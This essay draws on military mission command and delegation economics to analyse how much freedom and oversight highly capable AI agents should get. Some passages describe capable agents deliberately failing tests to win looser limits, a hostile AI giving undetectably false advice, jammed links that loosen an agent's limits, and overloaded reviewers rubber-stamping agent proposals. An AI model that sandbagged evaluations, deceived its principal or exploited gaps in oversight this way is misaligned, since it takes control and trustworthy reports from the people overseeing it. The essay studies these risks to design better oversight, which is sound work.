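# What military command shows about controlling highly capable AI agents

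## Mission command and the question it raises for AI agents

Delegating means giving someone else a task while remaining answerable for the result. The person or body that delegates is the principal, which in an army is the commander. Every principal has to decide how much of the work to prescribe and check, and how much to leave to the judgment of whoever does it. Armies have argued over that decision for about two centuries, and anyone who gives work to an AI agent now faces it too. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, memory and a goal, and takes many steps without separate instructions for each.

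Suppose an online shop has to move its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The engineer in charge can give an AI agent a list of steps: copy the records, compare the totals, point the website at the new database, shut the old one down. After each step the agent stops and waits for her approval. Or she can give it a goal and a reason: the shop must be ready to run on the new database by Monday morning with no record missing, because the supplier switches off the old servers on Tuesday. She also forbids it to delete anything from the old database, write to customers or spend more than $200. Switching the live website over is a reserved decision, which she makes herself.

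The difference shows when the agent meets a problem she did not foresee. At two in the morning, it finds several thousand records with birth dates in a format that the new database rejects. If it is working from the list, it stops until she wakes up. An agent working from the goal converts the dates and has the copy ready for her to inspect in the morning, but it may have swapped the day and month in half of those records while nobody was awake to notice.

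Control means all the ways a principal sets, checks, approves or stops what a subordinate or an AI agent does. The lost night is an example of performance lost to control, compared with what the same agent would achieve if it were left free and stayed faithful to the goal. The scrambled birthdays are an example of the damage that control is meant to prevent.

### Detailed command and mission command

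An officer would recognise the engineer's list as detailed command, which prescribes the method and requires permission to depart from it. Her goal with its reason is an example of mission command, which states the goal and its purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate. American doctrine has long paired the two terms. Major Christopher Wilbeck's paper on command in the Army's planned future force took both from the field manual of the time. The current U.S. Army manual, *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), defines mission command as the approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation."

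Mission command is used because no plan covers everything, no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, and the people on the spot usually see a threat or an opening first. If they have to report an opening and wait for orders, it may close. So the commander gives them a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, called the commander's intent, to guide them when the plan no longer fits. The engineer's remark about Tuesday gives an agent the same kind of guidance. An agent that knows about the supplier's deadline has reason to prefer a complete copy on Monday afternoon to a faulty one on Monday morning.

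Under mission command, commanders still supervise their subordinates, adjust how much control they keep according to the risk and the kind of operation, and remain responsible for how subordinates use the authority they receive. The engineer's limits illustrate bounded autonomy, which means freedom to choose any action within stated limits, with everything outside them forbidden or referred to a superior. Bounded autonomy and mission command often go together, but they can conflict, as a later case shows.

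### From Jena to the regulations of 1888

The German original of mission command is Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics". The usual story of its origin, which the U.S. Army manual repeats, begins with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The manual misdates the battle to 1809 and calls the Franco-Prussian War "Franco-Russian". In this story, reformers from Gerhard von Scharnhorst to Helmuth von Moltke realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The story spans decades, since Moltke was a small child at the time of Jena and became chief of the Prussian general staff only in 1857. He wanted orders to contain only the essentials, and he thought the advantage a commander hopes to gain from constant personal intervention was "largely illusory", because the commander takes over other people's work and then cannot finish it all.

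In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel dates the real beginning of mission command to half a century after Jena. Drawing on German research by Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg, he treats Scharnhorst's reforms as only a starting point. In December 1858 Prince William, the new regent, issued a cabinet order against "premature intervention by superiors". He held that it kept subordinates from learning independence and kept superiors stuck in their previous jobs. Albrecht von Roon led the reorganisation of the army, and his former pupil Prince Friedrich Karl put the order into practice in his corps. Friedrich Karl liked to tell of a staff officer whom a general rebuked for calmly carrying out an order. The general told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

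The wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71 tested the idea. Fairly young officers acted without waiting for orders, and more than a few times they made up for their superiors' mistakes. But such initiative was far from universal. Some commanders suppressed it, and some subordinates did not want to show it. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, one Prussian general still had to urge his subordinates to act independently.

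The "normal tacticians" who opposed mission command, among them General Wilhelm von Scherff, made a serious case that infantry attacks had become so complicated that an army needed uniform, binding procedures to bring its mass and firepower to bear. They argued that an attack would break down if every unit chose its own way. The army decided against them in its regulations of 1888. The word Auftragstaktik first appeared in print in the following decade, and the dispute continued until the drill regulations of 1906 reaffirmed the principle.

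Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War, mostly in defensive fighting on the Eastern Front, and found little independent action at the lower levels. Superiors could direct their units closely because they had radios and led from the front. One training document of 1944 put adherence to orders at 95% and deviation at 5%. At higher levels, he found that some generals used their freedom to go beyond the intent of their orders, or against it, out of ambition, rivalry and a steady overestimate of what an attack could achieve. Stahel concludes that there never was a golden age of Auftragstaktik. The method failed worst with senior, confident and often very able subordinates, which matters to anyone who wants to borrow it.

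### Seven principles

The 2019 manual replaced an edition of 2012, under which "mission command" had come to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a set of systems all at once. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, presented the revision as the result of lessons since 2012. It appears to be still in force in December 2026. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), issued in October, calls for AI and autonomous systems in units at scale, with command and control that keep pace, but it is guidance on warfighting and does not replace ADP 6-0. The manual rests mission command on seven principles:

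- **Competence:** commanders and subordinates can perform their tasks to standard, through training, education and experience.
- **Mutual trust:** each side has grounds to rely on the other, mostly from what they have been through together.
- **Shared understanding:** everyone has a common picture of the situation, the problem and the purpose.
- **Commander's intent:** the commander states briefly what the operation is for and what success looks like.
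- **Mission orders:** orders give the result to attain and leave out how to attain it.
- **Disciplined initiative:** subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act within the intent.
- **Risk acceptance:** commanders weigh risks and take some deliberately, since guarding against all of them loses the opportunity.

A principal can write down and hand over only two of the seven, the intent and the mission order. The rest describe people and their relationships, which armies build over years of schooling, exercises and shared service. A well-written prompt can therefore reproduce the orders of mission command without meeting the conditions that the doctrine attaches to them.

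### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Competence is the easiest of the seven to check in an AI agent. The most common measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) puts the figure at about four minutes in 2023. By August 2026 it had passed 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably, and stronger models have come out since.

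A sixteen-hour task takes an expert two working days and involves far more steps than anyone would want to approve one by one. This is the practical reason people who run agents have become interested in mission command. But the sixteen-hour horizon marks a 50% success rate, so a principal who delegates tasks that long and never checks on them should expect about half to fail.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a human 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Human abilities are more closely correlated. A commander who has watched an officer plan a river crossing can assume that the officer can read maps. With an AI agent, success at the hard task is weaker evidence about the easy one, so Nichols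 wants commanders to check results task by task, much as armies certify soldiers for particular duties.

### Three proposals for commanding AI agents

Nichols, a major and cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, argues that the Pentagon should stop "using" AI agents and start commanding them as subordinates. A unit would give its agents an intent, qualify them on real missions and learn to trust them by watching how they perform when cut off from their commander. He would begin with about half a dozen officers, each commanding a unit of agents for a year with a human staff of ten. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force. Authority could pass down a chain of agents, but he insists that, unlike in human command, all answerability would stay with the human commander, because an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind to punish.

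His evidence comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents on computers in his Maryland basement to find underpriced AI hardware before resellers do. He acknowledges that nobody audits him and that his experience in a basement does not translate to combat. He writes that he trusts the agents because he understands their behaviour well enough to limit the risk with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on their tools. Although he argues for command, these measures rely heavily on control, and they are closer to bounded autonomy than to the trust between officers that the Army has in mind.

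Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes much further. He assumes that in wars after 2030, AI will match or beat humans at every cognitive task. On that assumption, he expects AI to run military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements. He expects any country to lose if it keeps humans "in the loop" (approving each action) or even "on the loop" (watching, with the power to step in). The human contribution would be the commander's intent, so he wants officers to study war more deeply than ever. He supports these predictions with figures on speed. The American targeting system Maven made targeting five times faster, adding Anthropic's model Claude gave a further tenfold gain, and the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. These figures are good evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but they do not show that a force with no human approval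 beats a force with some, which his argument requires.

The most detailed proposal comes from Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*. They criticize "meaningful human control", a popular standard in the debate on autonomous weapons, which they define as direct human oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. They think this standard defeats its own purpose, because close control gives up the speed that autonomy was supposed to bring and depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. They propose that the human instead give the machine an intent and let it act within that intent. They also ask which principles of mission command can apply to a machine, using ratings from earlier work by Bunker. Competence and risk acceptance can apply, but mutual trust cannot, because the machine is unable to return the commander's trust, which leaves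 only one-sided confidence. The other four principles are rated "yes and no".

They illustrate this with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander sends the casualty to surgery on an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one, with orders to put concealment before speed and to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle then gives a brief-back, a subordinate's explanation, before acting, of how it understands the task and plans to do it. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a report, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when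 the news arrives, and the casualty reaches the hospital.

Mission command and bounded autonomy conflict in the case of the fallen tree. Under strict bounded autonomy, the vehicle should have waited for an answer, and the soldier might have died. Under ADP 6-0, it did the right thing, since a subordinate who cannot reach the commander must depart from orders that no longer serve the intent. But Hepworth and colleagues assume an enemy who jams radios. If losing the link loosens the vehicle's limits, that enemy can loosen them at will. The story ends well because Hepworth and colleagues wrote a vehicle that judges correctly. They recognize some of the danger. They describe a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant around because of a quirk in its reward function, and soldiers would take this for affection.

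All three proposals rest on arguments and illustrations, not on measurements of the same agents doing the same tasks under both tight and loose control. Whether AI agents should work under mission command depends on three questions, and there is better evidence on each elsewhere.

The first is what disadvantages control has, in armies and in AI agents, and when its benefits outweigh them. The second is which ways of stating intent and limiting authority have kept delegated action reliable, given that German generals with excellent training still used their freedom to act against the intent of their orders. The third is where the comparison between soldiers and AI agents fails. The comparison is weakest for a superhuman agent, one that makes better decisions in some domain than the best human experts. ADP 6-0 tells commanders to keep assessing their subordinates' competence and to delegate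 to those whose judgment they trust. A commander cannot make that assessment unaided when no human expert can judge the subordinate's decisions.

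## How control reduces performance

The agent that stopped at two in the morning lost a night's work waiting for the engineer to wake up. Waiting is the most visible of four ways control reduces performance. Orders also leave out what only the agent can see, supervisors get more decisions than they can handle, and agents lose initiative when they expect their superior to overrule them. Moltke's objection to constant personal intervention covers the last two problems.

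### Waiting for permission

Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 2 minutes while a person approves the result. It is idle for 17% of each 12-minute cycle. An agent ten times as fast would do the same work in 1 minute but still wait 2, so it would be idle for 67% of the cycle, and the whole process would be only four times as fast. Even an agent that worked instantly would have to wait 2 minutes for approval, so speeding up the agent can't make the whole process more than six times as fast.

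Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the original time speeds up by a factor s, and the rest stays as it was, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Here f is 10/12 and s is 10, which gives 4. As s grows without limit, the result approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 6. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents, where the part that doesn't speed up is the human thinking that unfamiliar problems require. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example with a lower limit. If writing the design takes a fifth of the total time, an AI that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the process would be only 1.25 times faster.

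The arithmetic assumes that steps happen one after another, and *Between Spark and Silicon* cautions that real work is not like that. An agent can start on something else while it waits. A principal can also accept the wait and use the agent's speed to get through more routine jobs. But extra speed saves no time if the work was already being finished before a fixed review slot, and doing other work in the meantime doesn't help when the decision is urgent, as it usually is in battle.

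The principal could also require approval less often. To lose no more than 17% of its time to two-minute approvals, the faster agent has to work 10 minutes between them, and in those 10 minutes it now does ten times as much work as before. The supervisor then has to either review the work a tenth as closely or take longer, which makes the agent wait longer again.

### What only the agent can see

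An order is based on what the principal knew when she wrote it. The U.S. Army manual gives examples of what can change afterwards: the enemy does something unexpected, a route becomes impassable, or a unit uses up its supplies faster than planned. The manual also quotes the American field regulations of 1905: "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate." Those regulations told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when its author could not foresee the conditions in which subordinates would carry it out.

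A subordinate can report what he sees and leave the decision to his superior, and sometimes this works well. But the report and the answer take time, somebody has to read the report, and a subordinate who wants a particular answer may not report everything. How much the superior loses by ignoring the subordinate's knowledge also depends on what the subordinate would have done with it. The economic model below quantifies this.

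### The overloaded supervisor

If each 2-minute approval takes the supervisor's full attention, she can give 30 an hour. That is enough for six of the slow agents, since each needs 2 minutes of her time in every 12. The fast agents each need 2 minutes in every 3, so she can keep up with only one and a half of them.

Queues form well before she reaches that limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take a varying time to handle, here two minutes on average. An agent then waits an average of four minutes for approval if the supervisor is busy half the time, and twenty minutes if she is busy nine-tenths of the time. Software teams already face this problem. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes a growing imbalance between the code changes that AI agents submit and people's capacity to review them.

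A busy supervisor may approve requests faster rather than let the queue grow. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who has had no time to study a proposal cannot tell which alternative would be better, and some may be much worse, so it is sensible for her to rubber-stamp what the agent proposes. The agent then has real authority while she keeps the formal authority, and she endorses many proposals that she would have rejected if she had understood them. The approval step still makes the agent wait, but it no longer provides much control.

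### Why agents stop trying

Moltke thought the unluckiest supreme commander is one who has to account for his plans every hour, either to a delegate at his headquarters or by telegraph. Such supervision ends independence, quick decisions and bold risks. Aghion and Tirole built a model to explain why this could happen even when both the subordinate and the superior are sensible.

In the model, a principal and an agent have to choose among several projects that look alike at first. At least one of them would be very bad for the principal, and at least one very bad for the agent, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. What happens next depends on who has found out:

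- If the principal knows, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her.
- If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. On average it is worth αB to her, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his preferences fit hers.
- If neither knows, they do nothing.

Her expected benefit, before the cost of her own investigation, is therefore

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

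The agent's effort makes a difference only when the principal has failed to find out for herself. His gain from trying is therefore proportional to 1 − E, the probability that she fails, so he tries less when she investigates more.

Suppose, for example, that B is 1, α is 0.8, and the agent's cost of effort leads him to choose e = 1 − E. If the principal never investigates, the agent always finds a project and she gets 0.8. Now suppose she investigates enough to know the answer half the time. If he kept working as hard as before, she would get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. But he halves his effort, so she gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Her supervision has lowered her result by 0.1, even before counting her time, when it would have raised it by 0.1 had his effort stayed the same.

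If she promises not to interfere, the agent has little reason to believe her as long as she may overrule him whenever she knows better. Giving him the formal right to decide makes the promise credible. Suppose that her favourite project is worth only a fifth as much to him as his own. With the right to decide, he raises his effort to 0.9, and she gets 0.77 instead of 0.7, although she is equally well informed in both cases. However, she can no longer stop him from choosing his favourite project when she knows of a better one.

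A superior who keeps the right to decide can also end up with less information. If their goals differ enough, a subordinate does better by withholding what he knows, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. A subordinate who has the right to decide does not face this risk and always gains from a better-informed superior.

Aghion and Tirole limit this argument to cases where the principal overrules an agent who was supposed to find out what the best action is. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, more checking makes people behave better. So a ban on deleting customer records should not reduce an agent's initiative, while a habit of rewriting the plan might. They also describe a compromise in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at some loss to herself. She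 therefore stops him only when a lot is at stake, and he keeps part of his initiative.

Waiting, missing knowledge and overload affect an AI agent just as they affect an officer. It is less clear that an AI agent can be discouraged. The model assumes a subordinate who would rather avoid effort and expects his superior to overrule him. Training might produce something similar if it rewarded AI agents for proposing whatever reviewers tend to accept, but a model of people in firms is not evidence that this happens.

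### The economic model of delegation

Principals need to control competent agents mainly because the agents' goals differ from their own. The economist Bengt Holmström worked out what a principal should do about this difference in *On The Theory of Delegation*.

Suppose a commander must decide how far a division should advance today. The right distance, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on a suitable scale, and only the division's general can see what it is. The general is too keen on attacking, so he always wants to advance to x + b, where b is his bias, the distance between the action he prefers and the one the commander would want. The commander's loss is the square of the error, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

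**The commander decides alone.** Her best choice is the middle, 1/2. The average of (x − 1/2)² over all values of x is 1/12, or about 0.083.

**The general has full freedom.** He goes to x + b every time, so the error is always b and the loss is b².

**The general is free up to a limit c.** He goes to x + b if that lies below c, and otherwise he stops at c. When x is below c − b, the limit makes no difference and the loss is b². When x is higher, the loss is (c − x)². Averaging over all values of x gives

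(c − b)·b² + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

Moving the limit c outward slightly adds loss at the rate b², because the general can act on his bias in more cases. It also reduces loss at the rate (1 − c)², because he can go further when he should. The two rates are equal when 1 − c = b, so the best limit is c = 1 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

The cases in which the limit stops the general, those where x is above 1 − 2b, also show why the limit belongs there. The average of x in those cases is exactly 1 − b, which is what the commander would choose if she knew only that x was above 1 − 2b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this condition in a general form. In the simple version, it holds for biases below one half.

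| Bias b | Commander decides alone | Full freedom | Best upper limit | Loss under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the commander should give the general full freedom. Deciding for herself would produce about eight times the loss, and limiting the general's freedom would reduce the loss only slightly. With a bias of 0.3, full freedom produces a larger loss than no freedom (0.090 against 0.083), but limited freedom produces a much smaller loss than either (0.054). With a bias of 0.5, the best limit allows the general only the choice she would have made herself, so she gains nothing from the general's knowledge.

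The model also separates the loss caused by control from the loss caused by bias. An unbiased general with full freedom would cause no loss, so if he is given detailed orders instead, the whole loss of 0.083 comes from control. If the commander puts a limit of 0.7 on him because she wrongly suspects a bias of 0.3, the loss is only 0.009. At least in this model, limits protect against disloyalty with much less loss than detailed orders do.

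She also could not do better with a more complex set of permitted actions, such as a list of distances with gaps between them. Holmström proved that a single unbroken range is best in this simple case. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) found that this remains true in a much wider class of cases, as long as the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

Asking the general for a report and then deciding usually works less well than it sounds. He wants to go further than she does, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and she has a reason to discount what he tells her. With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly tell her only whether x is below or above 0.3. She then orders an advance of 0.15 or 0.65, and her expected loss is 0.031, about three times what it would be if she gave him full freedom. Once the bias reaches 0.25, she can believe nothing he says. *Authority and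 Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal should hand over the decision rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. It also showed that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. This counts against routine approvals, which are a form of veto.

The range of x represents the principal's uncertainty. If x can lie anywhere between 0 and R, her average loss is R²/12 when she decides alone and still b² when she gives the general full freedom. Full freedom is better whenever b is less than about 0.29 × R, so more bias is worth tolerating when the agent knows more that the principal does not. If the range doubles to R = 2 and the bias stays at 0.3, the loss is 0.333 when she decides alone and 0.090 under full freedom, so she now does better by leaving unsupervised the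 same general she had to supervise before.

The rule that more uncertainty makes delegation more valuable has exceptions. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives a case with only three possible situations, not all equally likely, in which more uncertainty makes delegation less valuable. But the rule holds in the standard model, and it is the best economic argument for giving freedom to very capable agents.

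### What the model assumes

In the model, the general knows x from the start. The commander knows his bias, can see and limit what he does, and cares about her average loss, and no single mistake is very large. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some failures matter more than others.

Agents often have to work to find out which action is right. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent chooses how much effort to spend on finding out. The principal then often does best to forbid the actions near the one he would choose if he learned nothing, so that staying ignorant becomes unattractive. Depending on how much effort learning takes, she may even prefer an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the difference between their preferences lets her punish ignorance at little loss to herself. Restricting the agent can therefore remedy this form of the initiative problem.

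The assumption that the principal knows the agent's bias is harder to defend. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic for AI systems. They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if its values match hers almost perfectly. But delegating one particular kind of decision can make sense despite considerable misalignment, if the agent has better judgment than she does or has options that she lacks.

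*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adds an unknown bias to the model of the general and the halt line, and replaces the general with an AI agent. The upper limit could be a cap on spending or on the use of tools, like the engineer's $200. If the agent has full freedom, the principal's expected loss is the square of the average bias plus its variance, so uncertainty about the bias adds to her loss, as the bias itself does. If she knows that the bias is 0.2, the expected loss under full freedom is 0.040. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the expected loss rises to 0.080, which is hardly better than if she decided alone. The paper's formula then gives a best limit of 0.72, which reduces the expected loss to 0.044.

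Testing an agent before setting its limits may not help. If more capable agents are also more biased, the principal wants to give them tighter limits, but a capable agent can fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit meant for weak agents. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case the principal does just as well by skipping the test and setting one limit for all agents. If more capable agents are less biased, testing works perfectly, because a weak agent cannot fake an ability it lacks. Nobody knows whether more capable AI agents will be more or less biased.

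A limit also works only if the principal can tell when the agent has crossed it and can stop the agent there. She can do this when the limit is a distance on a map or a sum of money, but often cannot when it concerns the quality of a plan, especially when the agent is better at planning than she is.

Averages are a reasonable guide for someone who makes many similar decisions, but a principal who has no idea how likely the various situations are may care more about the worst case. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed limit then does not help her. With a bias of 0.3 and a limit of 0.7, the loss is 0.09 when x is low, because the general goes too far, and also 0.09 when x is 1, because the limit holds him back. Full freedom has the same worst-case loss. By this standard, she should give the general full freedom if the bias is at most one half and none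 if it is larger. She can do somewhat better by choosing the permitted actions partly at random, but few officers would accept orders chosen that way.

The assumption of moderate losses matters most for AI agents. In the model, the loss under full freedom is never more than b², the square of the agent's bias. Suppose that an agent with a bias of only 0.1 also causes a disaster once in every thousand decisions, with a loss of 100, and that the principal would never cause one herself. The disasters raise the expected loss under full freedom from 0.010, about an eighth of the loss when the principal decides alone, to 0.110. The principal's expected loss is still 0.083, so she now does better by deciding alone. The same is true whenever the agent causes disasters more often than about once in 1,400 decisions.

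A limit solves this problem only if it forbids the action that would cause the disaster. The expected loss then returns to 0.009, but it stays at 0.109 if the agent can cause the disaster by a permitted action. So a principal who fears rare disasters should forbid the actions that could cause them, even if these are far from the point where the agent's ordinary bias does most harm. The engineer's ban on deleting anything from the old database is a limit of this kind.

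Experience is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If an agent causes a disaster once in a thousand decisions on average, there is a 37% chance that its first thousand decisions will include none. An overseer would need to see about 3,000 decisions without a disaster to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and this assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not much is at stake.

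*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a still more suspicious principal. Her AI either shares her goals or wants the opposite, and she cannot tell which. It advises her on which patients to treat. A correct treatment counts as +1 and a needless one as −1. She knows that 40% of patients need treatment, and she gives the AI information that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI tells her so, and she gets 0.4. But a hostile AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This fits the overall figure of 40%, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

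She can protect patients by limiting how many of them the AI's advice can affect. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the information she provides singles out just 1% of patients. Even a hostile AI can then cause needless treatment for no more than 1%, but a friendly AI can help no more than 1% either, so the protection limits the benefit as much as the harm. The engineer could protect herself similarly by having the agent move 1% of the customers first, provided that a mistake with those customers cannot spread to the rest.

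## What wars and field experiments show about centralized command

In the economic model, a commander who gives detailed orders to a loyal general loses the benefit of everything he knows and she doesn't. Nobody can measure that loss just by comparing real armies, because they differ in many ways besides their style of command. The best-known comparison comes from Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and historian who spent decades quantifying battles. He estimated that German divisions were 20 to 30% more effective than the American and British divisions they fought in 1943 and 1944. Mission command was a German invention, but his figure doesn't show how much of the gap came from the Allies' tighter control.

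### How Dupuy measured an army

Dupuy's measure is the combat effectiveness value, or CEV. It compares how well a force did with how well it should have done, given its numbers, weapons and position:

CEV = actual combat power ratio / theoretical combat power ratio

Dupuy (1997), in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*, used the battle of Antietam in 1862 to illustrate the combat effectiveness value (CEV). The Union general George McClellan attacked with 89,000 men, and Robert E. Lee defended with 39,000. After allowing for the advantage of defending, Dupuy put Lee's theoretical strength at 0.71 times McClellan's. But Lee held the field, and Dupuy put his actual strength at 1.16 times McClellan's, using a score based on mission, ground and casualties. Dividing 1.16 by 0.71 gives Lee's army a CEV of 1.63.

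The CEV includes the effects of everything the theoretical ratio leaves out. Dupuy assumed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, so he credited the whole CEV of 1.63 to the generals and rated Lee a 10 and McClellan a 6. The CEV also depends heavily on the allowances made for defending and other factors. Lee had 0.44 times as many men as McClellan, so the allowances must have raised the theoretical ratio by a factor of about 1.6. With a factor of 2.65, the theoretical ratio would have been 1.16, the CEV would have been 1, and the two generals would have been rated equal.

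Dupuy gave the Germans an average CEV of about 1.2 against the Western Allies, from the landings near Salerno in September 1943 to the Battle of the Bulge in January 1945. Man for man, the Germans inflicted casualties at about 1.5 times the Allied rate. This fits his rule of thumb that the casualty ratio is roughly the square of the CEV, since 1.2 squared is 1.44. He gave one German corps a CEV of 2.4 against the Soviets at Kursk. A CEV compares two opponents, so a high one may mean that the other side fought badly.

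### Brown's recalculation

The most thorough criticism of these numbers is in Brown's *Draftee Division* (1986), a history of the American 88th Infantry Division. Brown was not neutral, since his grandfather had commanded the division and his father had served in it. But he accepted Dupuy's data on troops, weapons and circumstances, and objected only to the choice of battles and the scoring.

In 39 of Dupuy's 78 engagements, an American division fought a German one. More than half of the German divisions in those 39 were panzer or panzer grenadier divisions, the armoured and motorised formations that got the best men and equipment. Those two types made up only about a fifth of the German army's panzer, panzer grenadier and infantry divisions in July 1944. But the sample doesn't fully explain the gap in effectiveness, because by Dupuy's scores even ordinary German infantry divisions were 25%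 more effective than American ones.

The scoring matters more. The Americans were attacking in 36 of the 39 engagements, so the result depends on how much of the Germans' success came from their defensive positions. Dupuy multiplied a defender's strength by 1.5 in prepared positions and by 1.6 in fortified ones, but Brown found that operations researchers generally used 2.5 and 3.8. Using the higher multipliers leaves less of the success to credit to the German soldiers themselves.

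Brown also thought that Dupuy overrated artillery and aircraft. Dupuy gave one 105-millimetre howitzer the same weight as 1,288 rifles. Because the Americans had more artillery and air support, these weights raised their calculated strength and therefore lowered their calculated effectiveness. Brown adopted the operations researchers' multipliers and halved the weights for artillery and aircraft. The table gives the effectiveness of the German divisions relative to their American opponents, whose effectiveness is set at 1.

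| Opponents | Dupuy's scoring | Brown's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| American infantry and German infantry | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| American infantry and panzer grenadiers | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| American infantry and panzers | 2.40 | 1.22 |
| American armour and German infantry | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| American armour and panzers | 1.76 | 1.05 |

Brown showed that defensible changes in the scoring can reverse Dupuy's result. He also concluded that the Americans were the more efficient army, but his evidence doesn't establish that, because he assumed, without measuring it, that Dupuy's weights for artillery and aircraft were twice as high as they should be.

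Lawrence, who directs the institute that maintains Dupuy's model, replies in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* that the German advantage appears when the Germans attack as well as when they defend. If Dupuy had set the value of defending too low, German attackers should have looked worse than they were. The defence multipliers are therefore unlikely to explain a German advantage in the attack, although the weights for artillery still could.

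Other critics have found weaknesses in the method. Zetterling (1997), in *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943*, noted that the evidence for German superiority came largely from battles in Italy in 1943 and 1944. He also distrusted the scores for accomplishing a mission. The Dupuy Institute shared his doubt about the scores but had no good replacement for them. It also acknowledged that Dupuy's averaging had made the CEV mainly a measure of casualties. Geldenhuys and Botha, in *A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*, found mathematical discrepancies in part of the model and suggested fixes. The Germans may still have had an advantage, but 20% is small compared with the uncertainty in the method.

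### How much of the gap belongs to command

To explain a possible German advantage, the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld compared the German and American armies as organisations in *Fighting Power* (1982). He attributed it partly to command. German doctrine left more to the judgment of the officer on the spot, while the Americans planned in more detail and treated war more like a management problem. But he found differences almost everywhere else too. The Germans tried to send replacements to the front in groups that had trained together, while the Americans sent them one at a time, often to units where they knew nobody. The armies also chose officers differently and kept different shares of their men in fighting units.

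Because the two armies differed in all these ways, we cannot isolate the effect of any one difference by comparing them. Soldiers who know each other may fight better under any system of command, and so may soldiers with two more years of experience. Training and cohesion also make it safer to delegate, so the armies that can delegate most are likely to be good for other reasons. Lawrence recognises a similar problem in tracking effectiveness over time. Many German units declined towards the end of the war, so a better American score might mean only that the Germans had become weaker.

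Dupuy's own numbers are a further reason for caution. German panzer and infantry divisions had the same command doctrine, yet against American infantry the panzer divisions scored 2.40 and the infantry divisions 1.25. That difference is larger than the average gap between the German and American armies, and men and equipment probably account for much of it. And if the three Eastern Front divisions Sigg studied were typical, lower-level German officers were not using much independence by then.

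At best, the 20 to 30% is the combined effect of command, training, cohesion, experience and whatever else the model leaves out, so it can't be used as the value of mission command. Nor is it a strict upper limit on that value, because exhaustion and shortages may have hidden part of what German methods of command achieved. A modest contribution from decentralization is plausible, but the data are also compatible with none.

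### The Israeli army in 1956 and 1967

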